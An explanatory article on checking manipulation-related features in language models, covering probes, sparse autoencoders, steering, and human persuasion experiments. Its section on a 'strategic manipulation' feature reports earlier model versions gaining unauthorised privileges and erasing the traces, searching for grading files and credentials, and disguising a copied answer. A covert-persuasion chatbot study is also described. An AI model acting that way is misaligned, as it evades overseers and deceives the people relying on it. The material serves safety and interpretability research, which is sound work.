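# Validating manipulation-related features in language models against measured effects on people

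## What is a manipulation-related feature, and what would validating it mean?

A manipulation-related feature is a pattern in a language model's internal activity that researchers take to represent manipulation, or something close to it such as flattery, deception or emotional pressure. Interest in these features comes mainly from AI safety, because a developer who could detect manipulation inside the model might catch cases that are hard to spot in the text, and might be able to reduce the behaviour. But researchers can't tell from the pattern alone whether the model changed anyone's mind. Finding that out takes an experiment that records what people believe or choose and compares them with a control group. Validating a feature means checking whether its activity is reliably related to the effects measured in such experiments.

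### Activations, probes, SAE features and steering

A language model handles text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and passes every token through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for the token, often several thousand of them, called the activation. Most current chat models are transformers, in which each layer adds its result to a running total instead of replacing what came before. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the total after a given layer as the token's starting values plus everything the layers up to that point have added. This running total is called the residual stream, and researchers often take activations from it.

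A single number in the list rarely has a single meaning. Barez and colleagues explain that individual neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are fixed sets of weights, one for each number in the list. They measure how far an activation points along a direction by multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results.

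In a toy model, each activation has only three numbers. One token has the activation (2, 1, 3), and the direction is (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length 1. The projection is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.6. Another token has the activation (4, 5, −1), and its projection is 2.4 + 0 − 0.8 = 1.6, which is smaller even though the first two numbers in its activation are larger.

One way to find a direction is to train a probe, which is a small classifier. Researchers collect passages labelled manipulative or harmless, record the model's activations on them, and fit the weights that best separate the two groups. A probe that used the toy direction with a cut-off of 3 would convert the reading of 3.6 into a probability of about 0.65 that the token comes from a manipulative passage, and the reading of 1.6 into about 0.20. If a probe separates the groups well, the activations contain information about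 whether a passage is manipulative, but the model may not use that information, which is why Barez and colleagues class probing as correlational.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without labels. It is a second network, trained to rebuild each activation from a few active features out of a very large set:

activation ≈ constant + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction, each f is the strength of one feature on this token, and almost all the f values are zero. A person or another language model then looks at the passages on which a feature is most active and guesses a label for it, such as "emotional pressure".

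Steering adds λd to the activation while the model is generating text, where d is the direction (called a steering vector when used this way) and λ is the steering strength. With λ = 2, the first token's activation moves from (2, 1, 3) to (3.2, 1, 4.6) and its projection rises from 3.6 to 5.6. A negative λ weakens the feature. Changing the instructions in the prompt is a different kind of intervention, although some papers also call it steering.

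Much of this work uses "feature" loosely, for any direction or unit that seems to match a concept. Barez and colleagues define it more strictly, as a structure in the activations that both predicts the presence of a concept and is causally relevant to it, so that strengthening or suppressing the structure changes the related behaviour. A new probe direction or newly labelled SAE unit is only a candidate under this definition. Even a direction that meets the definition may not be the only one for its concept. In the survey's example, researchers found one direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but the model may represent refusal in other ways that nobody has identified. The same could be true of manipulation, in which case a low reading on one direction would be weak evidence that a conversation is free of manipulation. Another difficulty is that an activation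 belongs to one token, whereas a manipulative strategy may take many messages to unfold.

### Persuasion, manipulation and two kinds of harm

Persuasion is any communication meant to change what a person believes or does. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or undermining the person's reasoning. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study. They describe rational persuasion as offering relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeding only if the evidence holds up when the person scrutinizes it. Manipulation avoids that scrutiny, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. They treat deception as a type of manipulation but exclude coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's options.

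Their definition also includes the word "deliberately", which is hard to apply to a language model because it is unclear what would count as deliberation in one. Defining manipulation by how the influence works avoids this question but requires some evidence about how it worked on the person.

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two ways in which manipulation can do harm. Process harm lies in the attempt itself, which does not respect the person's capacity to decide. Outcome harm requires the attempt to change a belief or choice in a way that is bad for the person. A guilt trip that its target dismisses causes only process harm. A false scare story that gets someone to see a dentist they badly needed to see also causes only process harm, at least if it has no other bad effects, even though it succeeded in influencing them.

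Two measurements correspond roughly to this division. Propensity is how often a model produces manipulative cues, recognisable moves such as an appeal to guilt or a false deadline. Efficacy is how much people's beliefs or behaviour change compared with a control group. Akbulut and colleagues found that propensity did not consistently predict efficacy. They call the second measure "persuasive" efficacy because people in their experiments may have responded to honest arguments as well as to manipulative cues. A measured change in belief is therefore evidence of influence, but showing that the influence was manipulation requires a separate argument.

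### From the feature to the choice

Between an activation and a human decision there is a chain with five parts:

internal feature → generated text → what the person reads and understands → belief → choice

An invented conversation shows how the links can fail. Maria has £5,000 in a savings account and asks a chatbot whether to move it into a bond fund. She does not know that the operator has instructed the chatbot to promote the fund. Before the conversation, she rates the move at 40 on a scale from 0 (bad idea) to 100 (good idea). Researchers are recording a feature they have labelled "false urgency".

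Maria first tells the model about a phone salesman who said his offer ended that night. The model replies, "Be careful with anyone who says you have to decide tonight." The feature is strongly active because the reply is about false urgency, even though it is harmless and gives good advice.

A little later the model writes, "This fund closes at midnight, and a responsible parent wouldn't miss it." The deadline is false. The feature is active again, this time on a manipulative sentence, but Maria answers, "I've heard that one before," and would still give the move 40. She might also have skimmed the message and missed the sentence altogether.

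The model then writes that her account pays 1 per cent while prices are rising by 3 per cent, so her savings buy less every year. Maria looks up both figures, finds them correct, and raises her rating to 65. Her signed belief change is +25, which is the later rating minus the earlier one, with movement towards the model's goal counted as positive. In this example, she changed her rating because of a relevant fact that she could check. But someone who had only the two ratings and the average activation for the conversation would see an active "false urgency" feature and a large shift in the intended direction, and could easily conclude that the pressure had worked.

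The last link, from belief to action, can also fail. Maria now thinks better of the fund but leaves her money where it is because the transfer form is long. Someone else might sign the form just to end the conversation, without thinking any better of the fund.

One consequence of the chain is easy to overlook. Maria sees the text and never the activations. If two runs of a model produced the same conversation word for word, a difference in their internal activity could not make her react differently. In symbols, with Y for her later belief:

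P(Y | conversation, reader, activation) = P(Y | conversation, reader)

A feature can affect people only by changing what the model writes. It is useful as a predictor only if it detects something in the conversation that matters to readers and that a simpler measurement, such as counting manipulative cues, would miss.

### Four claims that need different evidence

"This feature has been validated" can mean at least four things.

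1. The label is right. The feature is active on manipulative text and inactive on near misses, such as a warning about manipulation. Testing this takes passages that people have judged independently. Maria's first exchange would count against the label.
2. The feature causes the model's behaviour. Strengthening it makes the model produce more manipulative cues, and weakening it produces fewer. Researchers can test this by intervening on the model and rating the output.
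3. The feature predicts human change. Conversations with higher activation go with larger changes in belief or behaviour, including among people whose data played no part in finding the feature. This requires activations and human outcomes for the same conversations.
4. The feature causes human change. People whom researchers assign at random to a model with the feature strengthened change more, or less, than people assigned to the unaltered model. Steering trials with human participants are the direct test.

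Barez and colleagues' strict definition of a feature covers the label and the model's behaviour. Both of its conditions can hold even if the model's output has no effect on the people who read it.

Success at a later step in the chain does not make up for failure at an earlier one. Suppose a feature labelled "guilt" actually tracks the length of a reply, and longer replies contain more facts. The feature might predict belief change well even though its label is wrong. Similarly, if steering a feature influences people, it must do so by changing the text, but that change could consist of better arguments. The researchers would then have found a persuasion feature and misnamed it. To justify the label "manipulation" with human data, an experiment needs some evidence that the text bypassed people's reasoning, as well as evidence that it influenced them.

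### Why measured effects matter in law

The European Union's 2024 AI Act makes some of these distinctions matter legally. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if the aim or result is "materially distorting the behaviour" of a person or group. The technique must distort behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause "significant harm". Article 5(1)(b) has similar wording on distorted behaviour and harm for systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation.

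The Act seems to define harmful manipulation by both its process (the technique and the impaired decision) and its outcome (the changed decision and the harm), whereas Akbulut and colleagues describe the definition as based mainly on outcomes. Because the Act also covers harm that is "reasonably likely", the ban can apply before anyone has been harmed.

*EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* requires all elements of the ban to be met, including a plausible causal link from the technique to the distorted behaviour and from that behaviour to the harm. The effects need not have fully materialised, but there must be sufficient indication that they are likely. Grounds for judging this include scientific knowledge and information about the system's impact on real behaviour. Lawful persuasion falls outside the ban. Intent is not required, so a system that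 picked up manipulative techniques in training can be covered. An activation record might help to show that a system deploys such a technique, but showing that the technique distorts anyone's behaviour would take further evidence, such as experiments with people.

The manipulation ban is in force. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), an amending regulation of 8 July, added bans on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material, but did not change the wording of points (a) and (b). The added bans took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The original prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025 and have been enforceable since 2 August 2025. Breaches can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide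 annual turnover, whichever is higher. About a year after the start date, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* noted that no authority had announced any enforcement action, so there is little enforcement practice to show what evidence a regulator would accept.

Researchers cannot ethically cause significant harm just to measure it, so Akbulut and colleagues used low-stakes changes in belief and behaviour as an indicator. A shift of a few points on a rating scale may be good evidence of influence but still fall well short of the harm that Article 5 describes.

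## What can be learned about such a feature without measuring influence on people?

Without measuring influence on people, researchers can gather evidence about whether a feature's label is right and whether the feature causes the model's behaviour. They can look at the text on which it is active, strengthen or weaken the feature and see what the model writes, and ask people to rate the result. Several studies from 2026 suggest that both the accuracy of the label and the feature's effect on behaviour are harder to establish than they look.

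### How a feature gets its label

A person or a language model usually labels an SAE feature by looking at the passages that activate it most, but those passages can fit more than one label. Suppose a feature's top passages are a phishing email, a sales script with a countdown, and a message from a fake relative who needs cash tonight. Both "false urgency" and "requests for money" fit all three.

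Researchers then check the description. One method is to give it to a second language model, which predicts from the description alone how active the feature will be on various texts. The description "requests for money" would lead to poor predictions if the feature were inactive on charity appeals and invoices. Another method is to steer the model with the feature and see whether the output moves towards the described concept.

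*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) drew 300 features at random from each sparse autoencoder, had a language model describe them, and steered the ones with valid descriptions on three prompts at a single fixed strength. GPT-5.1 compared the steered and unsteered output on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant that steering had not changed how closely the text related to the concept. A score of 4 or more counted as a success. This method is practical for hundreds of features, but a score for urgency, for example, may not reflect that the text has also become repetitive or less informative.

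Researchers can also start from the concept, collect texts that have it and texts that lack it, and look for the feature that best separates the two sets. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses labelled datasets to label features instead of relying on a language model's descriptions. Features labelled this way steered much better than earlier work had reported, though still not quite as well as prompting on AxBench, a benchmark for comparing such methods. So some of the apparent weakness of SAE features seems to have come from bad labels. But these labels depend heavily on the dataset. If every manipulative example involves a hidden goal, a feature for hidden goals will separate the sets as well as a feature for manipulation.

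### The "strategic manipulation" feature in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company released only to selected partners, reports a feature labelled "strategic manipulation". Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. It used sets of contrasting texts to find features for a list of concepts, including deception and reward hacking (getting a good score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded). It also included features that researchers had noticed in individual transcripts.

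During training, Anthropic regularly sampled transcripts of the model's work and recorded each feature's highest activation in each one. It flagged a transcript if this maximum fell in the top 1 per cent relative to a calibration set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters. The pipeline dropped clusters in which the feature was active for uninteresting reasons, such as the model reading about the concept or writing fiction. Researchers read the most concerning of the remaining clusters.

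In one flagged transcript, the model searched the file system for anything related to how its task would be scored, and eventually found files that specified the grading criteria. The "strategic manipulation" feature was active during the search, although the model was not trying to persuade anyone.

The label also comes up in two episodes from earlier versions of the model. In one, the model had used a configuration file to gain privileges it was not supposed to have, and "features relating to strategic manipulation" were active while it ran commands that removed the traces. The plural suggests that more than one SAE unit may carry such a label. In the other, the model accidentally saw the answer to its task, submitted it as its own estimate, and widened the confidence interval so that the result would not look suspicious. In both cases someone might have checked the work, and the second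 is close to ordinary deception, but Anthropic did not measure whether anyone was misled.

The feature may represent gaming a process for advantage, as when someone manipulates an election count or a set of accounts, which would fit all three episodes. It might also be active when the model manipulates a person, but the episodes don't test that. More narrowly, it may respond to reasoning about how a result will be judged. Researchers could separate these possibilities by measuring the feature's activation on a guilt trip aimed at a customer, which involves no grading, and on a student's honest search for a published marking scheme, which involves no manipulation.

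Anthropic's filtering step also matters for the label. Features can be active on text that merely mentions a concept, like the chatbot's warning to Maria about the phone salesman, so Anthropic had to go back to the transcript to check whether it showed the conduct or only mentioned it. Scoring transcripts by their maximum activation can also favour long ones. If each token independently had a 1 in 100,000 chance of crossing the threshold by accident, about 1 per cent of 1,000-token transcripts would cross it, compared with about 9.5 per cent of 10,000-token transcripts.

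The published episodes are the ones that passed this selection, and Anthropic presents them as case studies. They are decent evidence that the feature can detect conduct worth reviewing, but we can't use them to estimate how often it is active on harmless transcripts or inactive during misconduct.

Another feature from the same monitoring is labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". A bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, and the feature was active when the model decided to empty them instead. A researcher studying guilt-tripping might pick this feature because of its label, even though nobody in the episode was appealing to anyone's guilt.

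Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, released in two configurations called Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, includes a test of manipulative behaviour in which the model runs an influence campaign. A version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. But Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the test seemed too easy to distinguish between strong models and partly because the targets were simulated. Like finding a feature, running a behavioural test without human targets leaves the model's effect on people unmeasured.

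### When the label describes the context but not the effect

A label can accurately describe the passages that activate a feature and still be a poor predictor of what happens when researchers strengthen it. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. The passages that activated it most strongly often opened with phrases such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions", so they labelled it "AI self-disclaimer". If the label described the feature's effect, strengthening the feature should not reduce the number of disclaimers.

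They asked the model eight questions about its identity, such as whether it was sentient, and collected 96 answers at each of five steering strengths. The strengths look large because this model's activation vectors have an average length (norm) of about 1,577.

| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
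| Answers without heavy repetition | 29.2% | 89.6% | 92.7% | 12.5% | 0% |

Strengthening the feature removed the disclaimers. At +500 the model wrote like a philosopher pondering the nature of thought. But only 12 of the 96 answers at that strength were free of heavy repetition, so on this model the second effect is mixed up with a general breakdown of the text. The standard automatic check for broken output, which looks for very short answers and words repeated back to back, had reported no problems.

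Weakening a similar feature in Gemma-2-2B gave a cleaner result. At a strength of −200, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 97.2 to 61.1 per cent, while the share written in a collective "we" voice rose from 5.6 to 100 per cent. The text was about as varied as before. The new voice appeared alongside the disclaimer more often than it replaced it.

Labels were also unstable. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen gave four of the Qwen feature's top passages to two separate instances of Claude Opus 4.7, and both described introspective reflection. Neither suggested "AI self-disclaimer", although half of the passages opened with such a disclaimer.

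A single steering run can therefore confirm a label that would fail at another strength. Weakening a single feature can also mislead. Weakening any one of three related Qwen features at −500 left the model able to write a recipe or explain how to change a tyre. When the researchers weakened all three together, invented codes replaced the content in 7 of 72 answers, compared with none of 360 when they weakened other sets of three. If a model represents manipulation in several places, a developer might suppress one feature, see no change, and wrongly conclude that the feature had no role.

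The evidence comes from small models, and the result for sets of features replicated only partly on a third model, Llama-3.1-8B, once the researchers matched the overall size of the disturbance. A search through 50 Qwen features found no further convincing case of a switch in voice. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen attribute this to the model's tendency to repeat itself at the relevant strengths. They do not estimate how common such switches are, and they had no human ratings of coherence.

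Anthropic saw a related effect in its much larger model. In one episode, the model searched for credentials it had not been given. Strengthening a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" sharply reduced the searching because the model began to call the task unsafe and refuse. Weakening the feature also reduced the searching, but because the model never considered the risky route and did the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, moderate strengthening increased the bad behaviour before refusals took over at higher strengths. Anthropic suggests that such features represent both the forbidden act and the fact that it is bad.

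If a manipulation feature worked like this, strengthening it could make a chatbot warn its users about manipulation. People talking to that chatbot might then change their minds less than people talking to the ordinary one.

### When a predictive feature pushes the other way

Researchers often choose features to steer with by how well their activity predicts some behaviour. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that, in general, how well a feature predicts a behaviour does not determine what steering with it will do. This is because ordinary text shows only how activations vary naturally, while steering can push them in directions in which they never naturally vary.

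A regression that is accurate on ordinary text can still wrongly predict the effect of an intervention. Suppose two numbers in the activation, a and b, are always equal on ordinary text, and the model's output is 2b − a. On ordinary text the output equals a, so a regression on a gives a slope of +1. But if a researcher raises a by 1 and leaves b alone, the output falls by 1.

With access to the model's internals there is a better method. For a small steering step,

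change in output ≈ λ × average of (d · ∇F)

where F is the output of interest, ∇F (its gradient) lists how sensitive the output is to each number in the activation, and d is the steering direction. The dot stands for the same multiply-and-add step as in a projection. Guo and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, two Gemma models and Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks included naming capital cities, finding antonyms and doing arithmetic, and F was based on the log-probability that the model gave to the correct answer.

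For each task, they chose the ten features with the largest regression coefficients and steered slightly with each one on new prompts. The gradient correctly predicted the direction of the steering effect in all 380 combinations of feature and task. The regression coefficients were typically about 130 to 400 times too large, and they had the wrong sign in 50 per cent of cases on GPT-2, 43 and 21 per cent on the Gemma models, and 40 per cent on Llama.

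Those percentages exaggerate how often the true relationship is reversed. The coefficients are noisy, and in a simulation where the coefficient and the effect were truly equal, noise alone gave them opposite signs about 48 or 49 per cent of the time. Firmer evidence comes from the 80 combinations in which both the coefficient and the gradient prediction were clearly different from zero. The signs disagreed in 22 of these, and in 27 of 141 among features chosen by a different discovery method. Real reversals therefore seem fairly common, at perhaps a fifth to a quarter of the clear cases.

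None of these tasks involves manipulation, and all have a short correct answer that makes F easy to define. Applying the method to manipulation would require a numerical score for manipulative text. It would also require rerunning the steering at realistic strengths, since the gradient became inaccurate for many features when the steps were large. Still, the result is a good reason not to infer a feature's effect from its predictive value. A feature that represents noticing a manipulative cue could be active whenever the model writes one, yet make the model less likely to write another.

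### Asking people to rate steered text

Automated judging doesn't show whether human readers notice the effect of steering. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, tested this for six emotions: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. For each emotion, they averaged a model's activations on Reddit comments that expressed it and subtracted the average for the other categories. They added the resulting vector at every layer of an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, using eight strengths from 0 to 0.35.

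The 190 participants gave over 7,000 ratings. Each participant read the model's responses to one of 19 prompts, for all six emotions and all eight strengths, in random order. They rated how strongly each text conveyed each emotion, and how comprehensible it was, on scales from 0 to 7.

Average ratings of the intended emotion rose for five of the six emotions. Between the lowest and highest strengths, disgust went from 0.75 to 4.86, fear from 0.85 to 4.80, anger from 0.91 to 3.10, sadness from 1.35 to 3.54 and joy from 2.57 to 3.83. Surprise fell slightly, from 1.47 to 1.18.

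The study's abstract gives effect sizes of 0.616 for disgust, 0.540 for fear and 0.042 for surprise. These measure how much the ratings varied with the emotion the researchers were steering towards, rather than with steering strength. They are values of partial eta squared, which is the variation associated with a factor divided by that variation plus the leftover error. The values for steering strength are much smaller for five of the emotions (0.291 for disgust, 0.223 for joy, 0.113 for fear, 0.097 for anger and 0.068 for sadness) and about the same for surprise (0.043).

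These figures average over all six target emotions, so the fear figure, for example, includes texts that the researchers were steering towards joy. The interaction between target and strength is a better measure because it captures whether extra strength raises fear ratings more when fear is the target. It was 0.238 for disgust, 0.179 for fear and only 0.013 for surprise.

Stronger steering also made the text harder to understand, and this effect (0.488) was larger than the effect on any emotion rating. Diallo and colleagues recommend staying near a strength of 0.15. Readers also found texts steered towards anger more disgusted and sadder. An automatic emotion classifier mostly failed to detect these side effects on other emotions. Its scores tracked the average human ratings of the target emotion closely for disgust, fear and sadness (correlations of at least 0.97) but hardly at all for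 surprise (0.157). Individual readers disagreed a good deal. For the five emotions that responded to steering, the reliability of a single rater was between 0.24 and 0.43, while that of the average of ten raters was between 0.71 and 0.87. A study that had people label manipulative text would probably need several raters per passage too.

Participants rated what the text conveyed, and the researchers worded the task to separate this from what readers felt. Someone can rate a ghost story 6 out of 7 for fear without feeling afraid. Feeling afraid also doesn't necessarily change a reader's mind, since a false deadline could frighten her without persuading her to move her savings. The study did not record beliefs or choices. To measure influence, researchers have to ask people about their own attitudes or observe what they do, as in the trials of a relationship-seeking vector.

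Ratings of manipulativeness would have the same limitation, possibly to a greater degree. Raters are looking for manipulation, but a person being manipulated usually isn't. Readers may fail to recognise some of the most effective cues, in which case raters would score them low.

### Which of the four claims these tests can support

These methods can establish a correct label if people judge the passages independently and the set includes near misses. The evidence for the label "strategic manipulation" is much weaker. It comes from a few selected episodes, and the clearest of them involves no attempt to influence a person.

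To show that a feature causes the model's behaviour, researchers need to steer it at several strengths in both directions and check separately that the text is still coherent. The emotion vectors pass part of this test with human raters, but the study only strengthened the vectors and did not weaken them. Anthropic's account of the "strategic manipulation" episodes is observational, so it does not support a causal claim about that feature.

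These tests cannot establish the other two claims, that a feature predicts or causes changes in people, even if they succeed. Suppose that strengthening a feature raised the share of replies with a manipulative cue from 5 to 40 per cent, and that human raters agreed about every cue. Researchers would have shown a large effect on propensity, but they could not assume any particular effect on readers, because Akbulut and colleagues found that propensity did not consistently predict efficacy.

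The tests are still worth running before a human trial. Researchers can use them to find out, without exposing anyone to manipulative text, whether a feature has the wrong label or produces gibberish at the strength the trial would use.

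## How can influence on a person be measured well enough to test a feature?

To test whether a feature predicts or causes influence, researchers must measure how much a conversation changed the participants. In a typical experiment, each participant rates a belief, talks to a model, and rates the belief again. Researchers randomly assign participants to the conversation under study or to a control conversation, and decide in advance which direction of change counts as success for the model. A follow-up weeks or months later shows whether the change lasted.

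### What a control group adds

Suppose the average rating in the treated group rises from 40 to 52. In the control group, whose members talked to the model about an unrelated subject, it rises from 40 to 45. The effect of the treatment is

(52 − 40) − (45 − 40) = 7 points

The control group's 5 points might come from a news story that week, or from people thinking harder about a question after being asked it. Because the researchers assigned people at random, they can assume the treated group would have moved about as much without the treatment. Without a control group, they would have reported an effect of 12 points.

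The 7 points are an average, and researchers can't calculate the effect for one person because nobody has both conversations. Maria's signed belief change of +25 includes whatever drift she would have shown without the chatbot. This complicates testing a feature, because activations come from individual conversations, while the experiment measures an effect on a group.

The control conversation determines what the measured effect includes. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had their control group talk to a model about a neutral topic such as recycling or antibiotics. Comparing against that group measures the effect of the whole persuasive conversation, including its honest arguments. To isolate the effect of manipulative cues, researchers would need a control conversation on the same subject without the cues.

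### Signed and absolute change

If one person's rating rises by 20 and another's falls by 20, the average signed change is 0 and the average absolute change is 20. If the model was trying to raise both ratings, 0 is a fair summary of its success, although it doesn't show that the model may have moved one person the wrong way. If the model was trying to raise the first person's rating and lower the second's, both moved towards its goal, so changes in the intended direction should count as positive and the average signed change should be +20.

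Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, handle this with a multiplier:

signed change = a × (later rating − earlier rating)

where a is +1 if the AI argues for the statement and −1 if it argues against.

The sign of a change in opinion matters a great deal when a model argues against whatever each person already thinks. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a chatbot did this on universal basic income (UBI), a policy of regular cash payments to everyone. It argued against UBI with 903 people and for it with 519. If all of them had moved 10 points towards the chatbot's side, the average change in their ratings would have been −2.7 without adjusting the sign for the side it argued, because movements in opposite directions partly cancel.

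Absolute change is useful when the intended direction of influence is unknown, but random variation can only increase it. If people's two ratings differ by chance with a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 10 points, the average absolute change will be about 8 points even if the model has no influence. A control group is therefore even more important for absolute change than for signed change.

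Researchers can know the direction of a model's influence by giving the model a hidden goal, as Shen and colleagues (2026) did for the PUPPET dataset in *The Hidden Puppet Master*. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) adapted that method for 488 people who sought advice from a model with a harmful hidden goal.

### Why the earlier rating belongs in the analysis

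Someone who rates a policy at 80 may be having an unusually enthusiastic day, and will probably rate it a little lower next week even if nothing happens in between. This is called regression to the mean. Suppose ratings average 50 and have the same spread both times, and the first and second ratings have a correlation of 0.7. People who start at 80 will average 50 + 0.7 × 30 = 71 the second time, and people who start at 20 will average 29.

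A chatbot that argues against everyone's existing view would seem to have moved both sets of people by 9 points without influencing anyone. A control group drifts in the same way, so comparing the two groups removes most of the problem. But the groups may still start at different levels by chance, and subtracting the earlier rating from the later one doesn't correct for this. Clifton and Clifton (2019), in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, recommend estimating this equation instead:

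later rating = a + b × earlier rating + c × group

Here a is a constant, b is the weight on the earlier rating and is estimated from the data, group is 1 for treated people and 0 for the control group, and c is the effect of the treatment. Using the plain change score sets b to 1, and ignoring the earlier rating sets it to 0, so *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology* treats both as special cases of this equation.

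For example, suppose a treatment does nothing, b is 0.7, and ratings average 40 in the population. By chance, the treated group starts at 36 and the control group at 40. The treated group then rises to 37.2, while the control group stays at 40.

| Analysis | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Later ratings only | 37.2 − 40 = −2.8 |
| Change scores | 1.2 − 0 = +1.2 |
| Adjusted for the earlier rating | −2.8 − 0.7 × (36 − 40) = 0 |

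The first analysis suggests that the treatment backfired and the second that it worked. Only the third gives the right answer.

Regression to the mean is most likely to mislead a test of a feature when researchers look for a correlation within the treated group. If the earlier and later ratings have equal spreads and a correlation of 0.7, Clifton and Clifton's formula gives a correlation of −0.39 between the earlier rating and the change, whether or not anyone was influenced. Suppose a model pushes hardest on the people who disagree with it most. A "pressure" feature would then be most active in conversations with people whose ratings were going to drift towards the model anyway, so it would seem to predict influence. Adjusting for the earlier rating helps, but it may not remove the whole problem if the model responds to opinions that people voice in the chat but that the rating doesn't capture.

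### Stance and strength of belief

A person's rating can change without the person changing sides. Someone who moves from 40 to 48 still disagrees, while someone who makes the smaller move from 48 to 52 now agrees. Wu and colleagues measured both the signed change in rating, which they call a belief shift, and whether the rating crossed the midpoint, which they call a belief switch.

The 304 participants judged factual claims and opinions on a slider from 0 to 100 that could not be set to 50. They then read a short AI-generated response and moved the slider again. The responses differed in how many facts, sources and statistics they contained, and in whether the wording was hedged, neutral or emphatic ("undoubtedly").

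Neutral wording moved ratings an estimated 5.8 points further towards the AI's stance than hedged wording did, and emphatic wording moved them 3.4 points further. More detail added 3.7 points. Neutral wording and more detail also made people more likely to switch sides, but Wu and colleagues found no such effect for emphatic wording. If they had recorded only which side people took, they would have concluded that emphatic wording was no more influential than hedging.

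Participants' own reports of influence were less informative. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the AI's influence at 63.1 for neutral wording and 61.9 for emphatic wording, although the two wordings affected switching differently.

Wu and colleagues also asked people which side they thought the AI had taken, and people answered wrongly in 9.8 per cent of trials. People moved against the AI's actual stance in 19.3 per cent of trials, but against the stance they thought it had taken in only 12.2 per cent. A comprehension question like this is an easy way to check whether readers understood the text. Without one, a researcher might conclude that a feature predicts reactions poorly when some people had simply misread the message.

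The experiment used single messages written in advance, so it may not apply to long conversations. It also compared versions of the AI's response with each other, without a control group that read no response. A slider mixes agreement with certainty. In the pilot for their experiment, Smith and colleagues asked for belief and confidence separately.

### Choices with something at stake

Giving a rating commits a person to nothing, so it helps to check ratings against what people do. Hackenburg and colleagues ran two experiments with 14,779 people in Britain, using real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant entered their name and email address on a separate page and completed every step. A persuasive conversation raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

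A conversation's effect on attitudes was a poor guide to its effect on signing. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The best strategy for getting signatures, which let the model combine all the others, raised signing by 23.7 points.

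Those correlations are imprecise because there were so few conditions, and either result is compatible with a true correlation of 0.5. But in both experiments, how much people said they had learned correlated strongly with the effect on attitudes (0.87 and 0.85) and not with the effect on signing (−0.15 and −0.16). A feature that tracks informative text could therefore predict ratings well but actions poorly. Researchers who care about behaviour should measure it directly, as Akbulut and colleagues also did.

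The amount a person donates is a finer measure of influence than a signature. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) let participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a control group, people who had talked to an AI gave 21 pence more on average, and people who had talked to a professional fundraiser gave about 7 pence more.

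### Whether the change lasts

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026. In the three experiments on political attitudes, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, participants received another £1 and could again give some of it away, but the earlier conversation no longer had a detectable effect.

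Velez and colleagues tracked a smaller effect at shorter intervals in a pilot study. Whenever social media's effect on mental health came up, their chatbot either praised it or gave a balanced account. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations at first, 0.10 three weeks later and 0.03 after nine weeks, by which time the effect was no longer statistically significant.

A feature that predicts a rating taken five minutes after a chat may be predicting an effect that mostly fades. Testing the feature against lasting change is harder because less of the effect remains to predict.

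### Covert influence in ordinary use

The main experiment by Velez and colleagues is closer to everyday use than most studies of persuasion. They built their own chatbot, recruited registered voters from three US states, and let them get used to it for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (UBI), in a sentence or two and at most once per conversation, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used the unmodified chatbot. At the end, one of these two groups had a single openly persuasive conversation about UBI, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

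| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
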